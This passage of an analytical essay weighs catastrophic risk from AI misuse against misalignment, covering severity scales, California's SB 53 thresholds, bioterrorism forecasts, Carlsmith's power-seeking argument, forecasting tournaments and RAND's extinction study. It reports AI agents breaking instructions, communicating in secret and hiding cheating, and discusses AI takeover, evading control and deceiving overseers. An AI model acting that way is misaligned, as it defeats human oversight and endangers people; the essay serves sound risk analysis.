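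Suppose no grade 5 outcome is extinction, but a tenth of those from misalignment are permanent takeovers in which nobody dies. Expected deaths from misalignment then fall from 180,000 to 162,000. Experts using the graded scale would have put these takeovers in the top grade, but converting the grades back into deaths counts them as zero, which makes the world look slightly safer than if they were not possible.

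Saeri and colleagues also note that the entries within a grade may not be equally bad. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. If so, outcomes within grade 5 differ by a factor of a hundred, even without counting extinction. Experts may also have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss, and two people rating the same risk may have pictured different routes to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues recommend a separate Delphi study to agree on better entries. That would make the grades fairer, but extinction would still share a grade with much smaller disasters unless the scale gained more grades at the top.

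The study's other headline measure, average severity, leaves out even more information. It multiplies each grade's number by its probability and adds up the results, so the step from severe to catastrophic counts the same as the step from negligible to minor. Dangerous capabilities and false information had nearly equal averages, 3.49 and 3.44 out of 5, but experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and false information 12.8%. To calculate expected loss, an analyst needs to multiply each probability by an estimate of the actual harm in that grade, rather than by the grade's number.

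### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers also need a common measure for misuse and misalignment, though for a different purpose. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets duties for companies that train the most powerful AI models. Its text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to either of two results: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

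- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The first item is mostly about misuse and the last about loss of control. The second could involve either, since a criminal might release an agent or an agent might commit crimes unprompted. All the items share one threshold, so a developer can judge whether an incident was big enough to count without first deciding whether it was misuse or misalignment.

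The bloodless takeover fits this definition awkwardly. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would meet the last condition, but if nobody died or was seriously injured, the takeover would qualify only if it also caused more than $1 billion in property losses. A system that took over large companies would probably meet that threshold, because the law counts intangible property. The takeover would then qualify because of the assets the system took, and the loss of human control would add nothing to the measured harm.

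Another part of the law does better because it covers some events in which nobody is hurt. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A measure based on harm would score such an event at zero, even though it might be the clearest warning of misalignment anyone gets.

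The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. That may be a sensible limit on what a state can regulate, but the definition could therefore miss a human takeover by officials acting within laws they control.

The threshold's numbers are a policy choice. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and the final version also covers smaller incidents. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains that a paper he co-wrote for Harvard's Belfer Center uses the same threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, to define a major AI-enabled terrorist event. The paper takes these numbers from existing AI laws.

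California's threshold is far below the start of the Delphi study's top grade. An incident that killed 60 people or one that destroyed $2 billion of property could meet the California definition, but Saeri and colleagues would grade the first as substantial, two levels below catastrophic, and the second as severe. California's figures also work out to $20 million of damage for each death or serious injury, which is 200 times the rate at the start of the Delphi study's top grade.

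Probability estimates depend heavily on the threshold of harm. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Much of the gap between these and higher estimates could come from the difference in thresholds, although the tournaments also asked different people.

When a threshold is meant to trigger action, a low one is useful because a regulator wants to hear about a problem while it is still small. California's law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to assess catastrophic risks, plan how to reduce them and publish summaries of the assessments. They must also explain publicly how they define the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose such a risk, and they may set several tiers. The Delphi study's top grade works similarly. Saeri and colleagues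 use it to argue that society should not tolerate a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, and that argument holds whether the catastrophe kills a million people or everyone.

Ranking risks requires knowing how large each harm would be, but a threshold only separates harms above it from harms below it. A 1% chance of an incident that kills 60 people and a 1% chance of extinction are both catastrophic risks under California's definition, but the first amounts to 0.6 expected deaths and the second to 80 million. The death toll from extinction would be 160 million times California's threshold of 50 people and 8,000 times the Delphi study's threshold of a million deaths. A higher threshold narrows the range of outcomes above it, but any threshold short of extinction still groups together harms of different sizes.

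An analyst comparing misuse with misalignment can keep the threshold and divide the harms above it into bands. The bands could be 1 million to 10 million deaths, 10 million to 100 million, 100 million up to nearly everyone, and extinction. The analyst would also record whether any survivors could recover, and add a separate entry for permanent takeovers that kill fewer than 1 million people, or nobody. This requires more from experts than a single grade does, and their answers for the highest bands would rest on very little evidence. But the answers would at least show whether two people who both say "10%" are worried about the same outcomes.

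## Estimating the probability of each risk

Analysts have quite different evidence about how likely misuse and misalignment are to cause these harms. People have attempted biological and chemical attacks for decades, so an analyst can count the attempts, look at why most failed, and ask what AI would change. No AI system has ever seized control of a country, so an analyst estimating the chance of an AI takeover has to reason about what developers will build and how it will behave. Even if both estimates are 1%, they can therefore be wrong for different reasons.

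### Counting possible attackers

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers attacks by one to five people with no state or terrorist organisation directing them. The report, written for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the yearly chance that such attackers start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Its method is to multiply a series of numbers. For people with a PhD in laboratory biology and enough money for the equipment, the central estimates give:

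- people in the group: about 150,000
- could make a known virus in a laboratory: 20%, or 30,000 people
- could also get the materials and avoid the police: 65% of those, or 19,500 people
- would try in a given year: 0.3 per million, or a 0.6% chance of one attempt
- the virus spreads widely enough to start an epidemic: 20%, or a 0.12% chance per year

Righetti adds two larger groups with less training and runs a simulation that allows for uncertainty in every number. The result is 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

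Changing some of these numbers gives an estimate of the risk that AI adds. In one scenario, AI helps science and engineering graduates plan an attack and raises the share of them who could make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%. The number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises only sevenfold, to about 1% a year (0.15% to 13%), because most of the newly capable people have no PhD, and Righetti expects them to attempt an attack much less often than people who do. AI accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of that yearly risk.

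Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) reviewed the model and gave similar medians of 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent estimates would be.

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic with an engineered virus, but this record is only a rough check on estimates of the risk. A 30-year period without such an epidemic would have a probability of 96% if the yearly chance were 0.15%, 74% if it were 1%, and 4% if it were 10%. The record is therefore good evidence against very high estimates, but it barely helps to choose between 0.15% and 1%. Public records also miss foiled and abandoned plots. They show about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some specialists told Righetti that more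 than ten people a year intend such attacks.

It is also unclear whether attacks are so rare because few people have the skill or because few have the motive. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and wanted to kill many people, but it failed to make working biological weapons and turned to sarin, a nerve agent, which suggests that skill is the barrier. But Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, and that the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The barrier may therefore be motive instead. AI adds much more to the risk if the main barrier is skill.

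Righetti's estimate leaves out states and larger groups, so it is closer to a lower bound on biological risk than to an estimate of total misuse risk. The same method would be hard to apply to human takeover. Only a few heads of governments and companies have the means to attempt it, and past coups are weak evidence of what any of them could do with advanced AI.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

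Another approach is to ask people for the final probability directly. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, under various assumptions about AI.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
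|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are measures by AI companies against jailbreaking and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together they reduce the estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. The abstract of the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, gives the 1.5% and then the 0.4%, so a reader could easily mistake 1.5% for the starting point. The 0.4% is also an estimate for a world with a screening law, which the United States still lacked in early 2026, according to Transformer.

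Oddly, the experts gave a lower figure for AI that enables half of all non-experts to make a virus than for AI that does well on a test. Differences of this size are probably noise.

The condition for the 1.5% forecast was met in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team on the test. Most participants had not expected that until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' own forecasts then implied a risk of 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists later that year, their median was 0.3% again. The questions and respondents were mostly different, and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that people may overestimate how much a piece of news will alarm them.

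In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe this second survey, which accompanied a laboratory trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in building a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete the three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the first group (about five people) and 5.2% of the second (about four) completed them. After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

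A gap of one person does not rule out a modest benefit from AI, and newer models may help more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI let people with limited training match or beat experts at biology tasks done on a computer. Both results could hold if AI already supplies much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, Parry and colleagues' respondents would put the outbreak risk at 0.7%. This fivefold gain in laboratory success would only about double their estimate, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a virus that spreads.

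### Multiplying the steps to a takeover

The best-known estimate of this kind for misalignment is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith splits the argument for an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. Hadshar's later comparison of AI forecasts lists the first four probabilities.

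| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can affordably build AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
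| 5 and 6. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that is an existential catastrophe | about 37% together | 5% |

The 37% follows from Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised that estimate to more than 10%. Carlsmith's report predates ChatGPT, and much of the uncertainty about its first two premises has since disappeared. An analyst who now treats both as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other original estimates also gets about 10%.

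Multiplying six probabilities compounds small errors in each. Carlsmith's premises average roughly 60%, and six steps at exactly 60% give 4.7%. The result would be 11.8% if every step were 70% and 1.6% if every step were 50%. Two careful people who differ by 20 points at each step can therefore reach final estimates that differ by a factor of more than seven.

Some mistakes make the estimate too low. One is to treat the steps towards disaster as independent. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three steps has an 80% chance of happening if it is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. The chance that all three happen is 26%, the average of 51.2% (the hard case) and 0.8% (the easy case). Multiplying the overall 50% chance of each step gives only 12.5%, because it ignores that the first step happening is evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the later steps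 more likely. Another mistake is to leave out routes to catastrophe that skip one of the steps.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. An argument may omit a necessary step, such as nobody shutting the system down in time. If that step has a 50% chance, leaving it out doubles the estimate. People may also give each premise too high a probability because the whole story is vivid, or because they have already accepted the conclusion.

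Carlsmith's critics mostly worry that he underestimates the risk. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares calls the 5% much too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the six steps describe how humanity might fail, when they could equally describe what it must get right to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. If safety also requires several things to go well, multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable. This is a good reason to work through the argument in both directions, and Carlsmith restates the premises in an appendix to guard against some of these problems. Estimating in steps is still reasonable, since a single overall guess can hide the same mistakes.

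Righetti's calculation is also a chain of multiplied guesses and has the same weakness. For example, Righetti raises the chance that attackers overcome practical obstacles because those who succeed in the laboratory are likely to be unusually able. But experiments can test some of the links in the misuse model, as Active Site's trial did, whereas no experiment can yet measure how often power-seeking by AI systems would grow until it disempowered everyone.

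### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ideally, the same people would estimate both risks using the same thresholds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, came fairly close. According to Williams, it had 169 participants, including 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in various fields. They forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

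The organisers could not reward participants for accurate forecasts about 2100, because nobody can check those forecasts soon enough. For dates after 2030, they instead asked each participant to predict the others' forecasts, and rewarded accurate predictions. This encourages careful thought, but it rewards participants more directly for knowing what other forecasters think than for knowing what will happen.

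A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. Discussing how to engineer a deadly pathogen could be dangerous, so the organisers asked about pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, with no debate or written reasons. The table gives medians for 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
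|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered or natural pathogens cause extinction | 1.01% | 0.012% |

Superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe from engineered pathogens alone at 0.8% and the probability of extinction at 0.01%. The experts' extinction estimate for engineered pathogens cannot exceed the 1.01% in the table, because that figure also includes natural pathogens.

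Both groups ranked AI above pathogens, though the size of the gap depends on whether the outcome is catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters considered AI less than three times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause a catastrophe, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction. Most of them seem to have thought that a pandemic would leave survivors.

As in the Delphi study, the categories only partly match misuse and misalignment. The AI questions covered any deaths caused by AI, including through deliberate misuse, and the pathogen questions included weapons made without AI. The tournament therefore provides modest evidence that misalignment is the greater extinction risk, and little evidence about catastrophes from misuse as a whole.

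About 30 AI experts answered the AI questions, but only seven biorisk experts completed the final pathogen survey. The organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk, so Williams warns against treating the experts as typical of their field. Few people changed their minds during the tournament, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the forecasts on them. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July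 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The experts could be right that AI will advance quickly and still be wrong that it will kill people. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

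In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median AI extinction risk of 0.225% by 2100, or 1% if they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. By their own reasoning, having underestimated AI progress should move their estimate towards 1%. The next large set of tournament questions will resolve in 2030.

A smaller follow-up project brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the worried group initially put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Many participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but the groups' estimates hardly converged. Of the questions they found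 that would resolve by 2030, even the most informative would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

### What the events of 2026 add

Criminals and other attackers used AI more in cyberattacks in 2026. This shows that many people will misuse AI when it is cheap and useful to them, and that companies' safeguards do not stop them all. It is much weaker evidence that people will use AI to cause catastrophes such as pandemics. Attackers can retry a failed cyberattack within minutes, but making a virus takes materials, a laboratory and months of work. Many cybercriminals also want money, which a pandemic would not bring them.

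A rise in the number of attacks also does not necessarily raise the chance of a catastrophic one by the same proportion. If attacks double and one in a million is still catastrophic, the risk doubles, but it does not change if all the new attacks come from unskilled people who could never cause a catastrophe. Analysts need to know whether the largest attacks are growing, and they cannot tell this from a count of incidents.

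The main evidence on misalignment was the series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted outside their limits, including the attack on Hugging Face. Two writers on technology and the environment argue in Breakthrough Journal that people have read too much into such cases. They say the agents broke instructions, communicated in secret and covered up cheating because training had rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI had also given the agents impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured test environment, and turned off safeguards that its commercial products use. The writers see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

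These are good reasons not to treat the incident as a small takeover. But the explanation also supports part of the case for concern, because Shah and colleagues' hypothetical trading system learns to commit fraud in the same way. The agents did not need consciousness or malice to do damage. The fact that the safeguards were weak is only partly reassuring, since developers run their newest models in their own test environments first.

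The incident supports Carlsmith's premise that developers will struggle to build systems that stay within their limits. It falls far short of the $1 trillion of damage in the fourth premise, and it provides almost no evidence about whether humans would permanently lose control. An analyst can roughly estimate the update by asking how much more likely such incidents are in a world heading for an AI takeover than in one that is not. Starting from 5%, an incident that is twice as likely in the first world raises the estimate to 9.5%. If it is only 1.1 times as likely, because clumsy training produces such behaviour in either world, the estimate rises to 5.5%.

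### The dispute over putting numbers on it

The Breakthrough Journal writers also distrust catastrophe estimates in general, because they have seen claims of environmental doom that seemed precise but, in their view, rested on weak assumptions. A good deal of evidence supports the sceptics. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly risk without AI help runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. Righetti also notes that experts in a 2005 survey put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, which is hard to reconcile with how rare serious attacks of this kind are.

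The wording of a question can affect an estimate more than anything the respondent knows. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed to a survey of the public in which estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. A member of the institute's staff replied that the effect was probably smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions, but agreed that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities. Karger also says that nobody yet knows how best to obtain such forecasts.

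A sceptic can conclude that an expert who says "3%" is expressing a mood more than reporting a measurement, and that printing the figure beside another expert's "1.01%" makes the comparison look scientific when it is not. On this view, an honest analyst would describe the ways a disaster could happen, fix the obvious weaknesses, and leave out the probabilities.

Karger answers that people who make decisions about these risks already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. Stating a number at least lets others see where they disagree. Carlsmith similarly argues that we often act on bets about the future even when we make no explicit forecast.

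As an invented example, suppose a DNA screening rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the chance of the epidemic in Righetti's model, which kills 2.5 million people on average. Righetti values a life at about $8.75 million, so the lives lost would be worth about $22 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the yearly chance of the epidemic without the rule is above roughly 0.009%, or 1 in 11,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower than that, even if no official has ever estimated it.

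This reply is convincing for decisions like the screening rule, where even the bottom of Righetti's range is above the break-even point, so the exact probability doesn't matter. It is much weaker for ranking two risks. If one estimate is twice another and each could be wrong by a factor of ten, a funder can learn very little from their order. The sceptics are right to distrust the decimals in the tournament's medians, and most differences between misuse and misalignment estimates are small compared with the uncertainty in each.

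### Five years or a century

An estimate's horizon (the period it covers) can change which risk looks larger, even when people agree on the facts. Superforecasters in the tournament thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause human extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to do so by 2100 (0.38% against 0.074%). Most of the danger they saw from AI depended on systems that nobody had built, whereas nuclear weapons already exist.

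Misuse and misalignment may have a similar relationship. Suppose that misuse has a constant 0.1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and that misalignment has a 0.01% chance a year for the first five years, while AI systems are too weak or too closely watched to pose much risk, and a 0.2% chance a year after that. Each figure below is for one risk on its own.

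| Horizon | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 17.4% |

Misuse is ten times as large a risk as misalignment over five years. Misalignment becomes the larger risk over periods longer than about nine and a half years, and it is nearly twice as large over a century.

Misuse could also become the larger risk over a longer period. If misalignment carries a 0.5% risk a year during a ten-year transition, and none after researchers solve the problem, its cumulative probability stops growing at 4.9%. Misuse at 0.1% a year reaches only 1% in those ten years but 9.5% over a century. Which pattern is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can solve alignment permanently and whether defences against misuse improve as fast as the weapons.

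Comparing estimates over different periods can also mislead, even when forecasters agree about the future. The 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic covers only 2028, while the experts' 3% for extinction from AI covers the whole period to 2100. If the epidemic risk stayed at 0.3% a year from 2028 to 2100, it would add up to about 20%. Even then, the two figures would measure different harms, because the first is for an epidemic of 100,000 deaths and the second is for extinction. The Delphi study's estimates end in 2030 and use a threshold of a million deaths, so they aren't directly comparable with either figure.

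Sceptics and worried experts also disagree partly about timing. In Karger's follow-up project, both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Asked about the next 1,000 years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Some of the jump from the sceptics' 0.1% arises because this question covered more than extinction, including a fall of at least half in the human population through misuse or misalignment. But the sceptics were confident only that any disaster was likely to come later, not that AI would stay safe.

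## Whether misuse could cause human extinction

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought engineered pathogens were 80 times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 as to cause extinction. For AI, the ratio was less than six. If they were right, extinction makes up a much larger share of the danger from AI than of the danger from engineered pandemics. Misalignment might then rank above misuse on a scale that weights extinction heavily, even if misuse caused disasters more often. The ranking therefore depends a good deal on whether people using AI could kill everyone.

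Sienicki and Sienicki argue that showing a disaster could be enormous does not show that it could cause extinction. Because people live in many places and circumstances, one would also have to explain why nobody could stop the harm, why no group would escape it, and why none of the survivors could adapt.

### How many people would survive

Suppose a disease infects all 8 billion people alive.

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors |
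|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |

The first row has a rough precedent in the epidemics that followed European contact with the Americas. They killed an estimated 90% of the Indigenous population, but that took several diseases and about a century. To reach the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors, a disease that infected everyone would have to kill more than 99.9999% of them.

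The disease would also have to reach nearly everyone. If 1% of people never caught it, 80 million would survive even if it killed every person it infected. To leave fewer than 5,000 alive, it could miss no more than about one person in 1.6 million. People live on remote islands, on ships and in Antarctic research stations, and many others would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. In 1918, American Samoa closed its ports and had no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

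People who survive a pandemic through isolation are also better off than those who survive by luck. A disease that kills 99.99% of a city of a million leaves about 100 people, most of whom have lost everyone they know. An island that keeps the disease out still has its families, farms and doctors. Neither outcome is extinction, though whether either group could rebuild a civilisation is a separate question.

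### The RAND study

RAND, an American research organisation, examined these limits in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try. Their findings bear on misuse too, because a weapon's physical effects are the same whether a person or a machine uses it.

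The team judged nuclear weapons to be the weakest threat. It concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors. The blasts could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

For pathogens, the team concluded that it "cannot rule out the possibility" of extinction, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). Vermeer's article goes a little further, saying that attackers could probably achieve close to 100% lethality and that the main obstacle would be communities that isolate themselves.

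The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, a deliberate attempt to make the climate unliveable. The team thought ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, though the team could not say what AI would contribute.

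Vermeer concludes that wiping out humanity would be very hard but not impossible. That summary is fair, but it makes the hypothesis sound better supported than it is, because one scenario is unresolved and another may refute it. The geoengineering result probably matters less for misuse than for the hypothesis. Causing extinction through geoengineering would require a huge industrial effort that other countries failed to notice. Only a government could plausibly manage that, and its own people would die too.

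Another limitation, acknowledged in the report, is that the study mostly tests one method at a time. A capable attacker might combine several, so that no single method would have to kill everyone. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Therefore, although the survivor table above is a guide to what one disease could do, it is of little use for judging the effects of a sustained campaign.

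In all three scenarios, the team found extinction implausible unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it. An AI that tried would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to avoid detection for long enough

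### Who would want everyone dead

Nearly all human attackers would have no wish to cause human extinction. Most violent groups want something that depends on other people surviving, such as territory, money, political change or converts. A weapon that killed everyone would also kill the attackers' families and supporters. Governments have the same reason to avoid using such a weapon, and they have more to lose.

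Some religious and political movements, however, have hoped for the end of the world, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In the discussion below Michael Dickens's essay *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), readers disagreed about how much such groups matter. One thought that states capable of making a world-ending pathogen have not done so because none of them wants the world to end, and that terrorist groups are therefore the main concern. Another suggested that a state or group on the verge of collapse might use such a pathogen as a last resort, much as some nuclear doctrines envisage for nuclear weapons.

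Rare motives can still matter if enough people have the means. Righetti's model gave roughly a 1% yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic once AI helps science graduates. If one in 50 of those attackers (an invented figure) wanted to kill everyone, the chance of an epidemic started by such a person would be 0.02% a year, or about 1.5% over 75 years. That is too large to ignore, but it doesn't account for whether the epidemic could kill everyone. Righetti's threshold for an epidemic was 10,000 deaths, and most of the difficulty of causing extinction lies in getting from there to 8 billion.

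An attacker might also cause far more harm than intended, since nobody can recall a disease after releasing it. RAND's team thought accidental extinction was implausible for the weapons it studied, but that judgement may not hold for weapons that don't exist yet.

### Finishing the job

People and machines differ most on RAND's third requirement, operating without human support. One attack might kill most of humanity, but killing the rest would require finding scattered communities that knew they were in danger. By then a human group would be running out of food and fuel and losing members, possibly to its own weapon. An AI system that had taken control could keep looking for survivors for decades.

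RAND wrote its four requirements for AI. The table applies them to human attackers as well.

| Requirement | Human group | AI system that has taken control |
|---|---|---|
| Aims at extinction | Very rarely | Possibly, or people die as a side effect of its other aims |
| Controls key physical systems | Some governments do | Yes, by assumption |
| Operates without human support | No, unless machines carry on for it | Only once machines can run power plants and chip factories |
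| Deceives people and avoids detection | For a while | Has less need to hide |

The first row differs from RAND's view that extinction requires intent. For instance, an AI in control might cover farmland with power stations and data centres, and people would starve even though the AI did not aim to kill them.

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND's study leaves out what an AI could do after people lose control. The study measures how hard it is to kill everyone directly, but a conqueror seldom needs to do that to take control. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. An AI that had gained power over people by force, persuasion or both could cause their extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

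Rotterdam is a loose comparison because the bombing came after four days of invasion by a much stronger army, so the death toll understates the force behind the surrender. Still, the objection is a good one. Taking control requires far less killing than causing extinction, and it removes most of the obstacles RAND identified, because isolated communities are much safer from a disease than from a government that can send machines after them. But the objection assumes that an AI could gain control, and much of the disagreement over estimates like Carlsmith's is about whether it could.

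The difference between machines and people also has limits, because AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips, cables and repairs, as Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues point out in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. An AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon stop working. The researchers think full automation of these industries is a long way off, and that each step towards it gives people a chance to intervene. This is a strong argument against the risk of a sudden attack by an AI that still needs human workers, but it is weaker for an AI that already has control, which could keep people working until machines could replace them.

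AI could also remove the limit for human attackers. Someone who wanted everyone dead could instruct an obedient AI system to carry on after the attacker's death. If the system could run its own power supply and machinery, it would meet RAND's third requirement for the attacker. This misuse would require about as much AI capability as an AI takeover. Once AI reaches that level, the two risks differ mainly in whether the aim comes from a person or from the AI. A would-be dictator with the same system would have no reason to kill everyone, because a permanent dictatorship needs at least its rulers alive.

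### Whether future biology removes the limits

Most of the reassuring arguments are based on what weapons can do now. Dickens accepts that nobody in 2026 could make an airborne pathogen that kills everyone it infects, because the science does not exist, but expects humanity to have that knowledge within about a hundred years even without AI, and sooner if AI speeds up research. People would then have some ability to cause extinction, compared with almost no ability now, whether or not defence was easier than attack.

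On this view, training AI models to refuse dangerous requests would not be enough. Users might get around the refusals, or a competitor might release a model without them. AI that accelerates legitimate research also adds to public knowledge, which an attacker could use without asking an AI for help.

The argument makes it hard to believe that the risk will stay near zero forever, but it does not show that the risk will become large, because that depends on the defences Dickens sets aside. Readers of the essay replied that AI can also speed up defence, and one compared biology with computer security, where companies can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. Another reader thought this comparison was too hopeful, arguing that nobody has shown defenders can win in biology as they can in computer security, and that the response to COVID-19 was discouraging. The second reader seems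 closer to the truth, at least for now, because a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, while new vaccines and better ventilation take months or years to reach people.

Experts also disagree about how much worse an engineered disease could be than a natural one. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, doubts that biological misuse poses an existential risk in the near term. Manheim argues that making any biological weapon is very hard, making one much worse than natural diseases is harder still, and few groups have the skill. The AI tools that might help them would also help defenders. Manheim finds it very implausible that anyone would find something even ten times as bad as natural disease. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 3% to 5% of the world's population, so a pandemic ten times as deadly would kill roughly 30% to 50% and leave billions of people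 alive.

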